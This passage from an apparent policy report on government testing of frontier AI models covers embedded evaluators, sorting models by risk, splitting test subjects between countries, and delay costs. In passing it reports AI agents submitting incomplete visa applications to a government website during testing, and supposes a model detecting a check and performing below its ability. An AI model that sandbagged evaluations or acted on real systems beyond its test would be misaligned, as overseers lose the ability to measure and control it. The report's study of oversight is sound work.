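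GovAI recommends giving evaluators access similar to that of an AI company's employees. An evaluator with this access could see a new ability at an early checkpoint and write a test for it months before release. The evaluator could also watch how the company uses its own agents.

Release tests miss some of what happens inside a company. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover this case, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. Clayton's task force is considering mandatory incident reporting, and its recommendations are due around February 1, 2027. A reporting duty would cost much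 less than embedded staff, but the government would learn of a problem only after the company had noticed it.

Embedding evaluators requires many staff. Placing three at each of six American developers would take 18 people, who at $210,000 each would cost about $3.8 million a year, more than a third of CAISI's budget, before any spending on computing. The companies could pay, but that would raise the same doubts about independence as with the accord's auditors.

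So far, embedding evaluators depends on the companies' pledges, and the accord's December milestones, as CNA reports them, do not require the companies to admit them. The companies could show that they have kept their pledges by naming the evaluators, listing the systems the evaluators can see, and letting them publish a first report without the company's approval.

Evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers for years may also come to see things as the company does. They could become reluctant to embarrass colleagues, or hope for a job at the company. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, and it limits how long they can stay at one site. AI evaluators could rotate too, although each newcomer would need weeks to learn the company's systems. A team outside the company could review the evaluators' reports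 and repeat some of the tests.

Developers have their own reason for caution, because an evaluator who moves from one laboratory to another carries knowledge of both. Strict limits on what evaluators can take with them would help, as long as evaluators can still report a danger.

### Sorting models by risk

An institute can save a great deal of work by giving its full test only to the models most likely to bring new dangers. Minor updates would get a short automated check. Suppose that 24 models come out in a year, that a full test takes eight person-months, and that a short check takes half a person-month. If six models need the full test, the year's work is:

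6 × 8 + 18 × 0.5 = 57 person-months

Giving all 24 models the full test would take 192 person-months. That is the difference between about five people working all year and 16.

The total is 57 only if the institute knows in advance which six models need the full test. If it has to run the short check on every model to find out, the total rises to 60, still less than a third of 192.

The saving is smaller at busy times. A test that takes eight person-months needs eight people if it must be finished within a month. Eight American models came out in September 2026. If two had needed full tests and six only short checks, the work would have taken 19 people that month, compared with 64 if all eight had needed full tests. With access during training, two people could do the same full test over four months. Sorting and standing access therefore work better together than either does alone.

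Existing rules already sort models in a basic way, the executive order by hacking ability and the EU's AI Act by the amount of computing used in training. Saxena reports that the FRONTIER Act would also base a company's obligations on what its system can do.

A testing institute would need several signals to decide when a model needs a full test, because any single one can be misleading. Good reasons for a full test would include a large jump in scores on the institute's unpublished questions, new tools that let the model act for longer without supervision, or extra training in hacking like that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber. A model's name and version number are poor guides because the developer chooses them.

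Small updates can add up to a large change even if no single update triggers a full test. Suppose the institute runs a full test whenever a model's score rises by at least ten points, and three updates in a row each add four. If it compares each model only with the one before, it never runs the test, but if it compares each model with the last one it fully tested, it finds a 12-point gain at the third update and runs the test.

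The short check may also miss a danger that nobody wrote questions for, or a model may detect the check and perform below its ability. The institute could guard against this by giving a full test to one randomly chosen minor update each year. That would raise the workload from 57 to 64.5 person-months and give some idea of what the short checks were missing.

### Dividing subjects between countries

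When two institutes both run the full test on the same model, they may duplicate much of the work. If CAISI and UK AISI each spent eight person-months on each of the same six models, they would use 96 person-months in total. If they divided the subjects and shared the results, they could do the same testing in 48 person-months, plus time for coordination. For example, UK AISI might test for hacking and autonomous behavior while CAISI tested for chemical and biological weapons risks. Singapore and Japan could build on their experience of testing models in many languages.

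Dividing the testing among national institutes by field would require fewer staff and could improve the tests, because each institute would have time to build harder ones in its own field. It would not require a new international body. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI share information, collaborate and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries the bill classes as foreign adversaries.

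Secrecy would limit the arrangement, because the most useful questions about weapons may rest on knowledge that a government won't share even with close allies. Britain and the United States have shared nuclear weapons secrets under a treaty since 1958, so they are better placed than most pairs of countries to exchange such knowledge, but the international network has ten members. Developers would also have to give each institute access to the model. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI shows how quickly one country could lose its part of the work.

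Governments can arrange secrecy more easily than trust in each other's tests. If the British institute found no dangerous hacking ability in a model, American officials would have to believe that the institute had tried hard enough to find it. Each government will also want to know about threats to its own networks without waiting for a foreign report.

A looser division would address some of these concerns. Each subject could have one lead institute, and the others could rerun a sample of its tasks. Rerunning a fifth of them would take far less time than a second full test, and a large difference between the scores would show that something had gone wrong. The joint exercises of 2024 and 2025 gave the institutes some practice in finding such differences. They could begin with unclassified tests of open-weight models, which do not require the developer's permission, to find out whether they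 trust one another's results before relying on them for an unreleased model.

### Whether more testing would slow companies down

Most of these remedies would add people, meetings or checks before a release. David Sacks, who still advises Trump, has warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever oversees it, according to the article carried by Hindustan Times. Moving the work from the NSA to CAISI would not answer that concern. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports a related argument from Trump, that a slowdown could help Chinese firms.

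The concern about competition is strongest when a company waits for a test and its rivals don't. A leading model typically stays ahead for only about seven weeks, so a company that waited 30 days could lose more than half that time, along with customers who might not come back. Some companies would respond by withdrawing from a voluntary system.

Delay can also harm the public. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help hospitals and power companies fix them, and attackers with another model won't wait for the test to finish. Small developers would find heavy testing especially hard, because they have fewer engineers to help the testers and fewer products to sell while they wait.

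The effect on the American lead over China is easier to limit. If every American model came out a month later, the lead in released models would shrink by about a month in total, not a month per release, as long as companies kept training new models during the tests. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months, which a month's delay would have cut to about seven. But UK AISI estimated a smaller gap in hacking, so a month would matter more there.

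Testing also doesn't have to add a full month to the schedule. Government testers can work while the developer finishes its own tests and prepares the launch, and the executive order lets a company release its model even if the government testers haven't finished. With sorting, most models would need no more than a short check. Clayton said in October that the government should be informed at each step without "holding people back", and a fixed deadline for the testers would be one way to do both.

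Companies already face delays that they can't plan for, such as the 18 days of restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Routine tests would not necessarily have prevented those restrictions, but a company can plan around a test that it knows will take 30 days.

Sacks's warning is a good reason to run few full tests and set firm deadlines for them, but a weaker reason to skip testing a model whose developer intends to publish the weights, because publication can't be undone.
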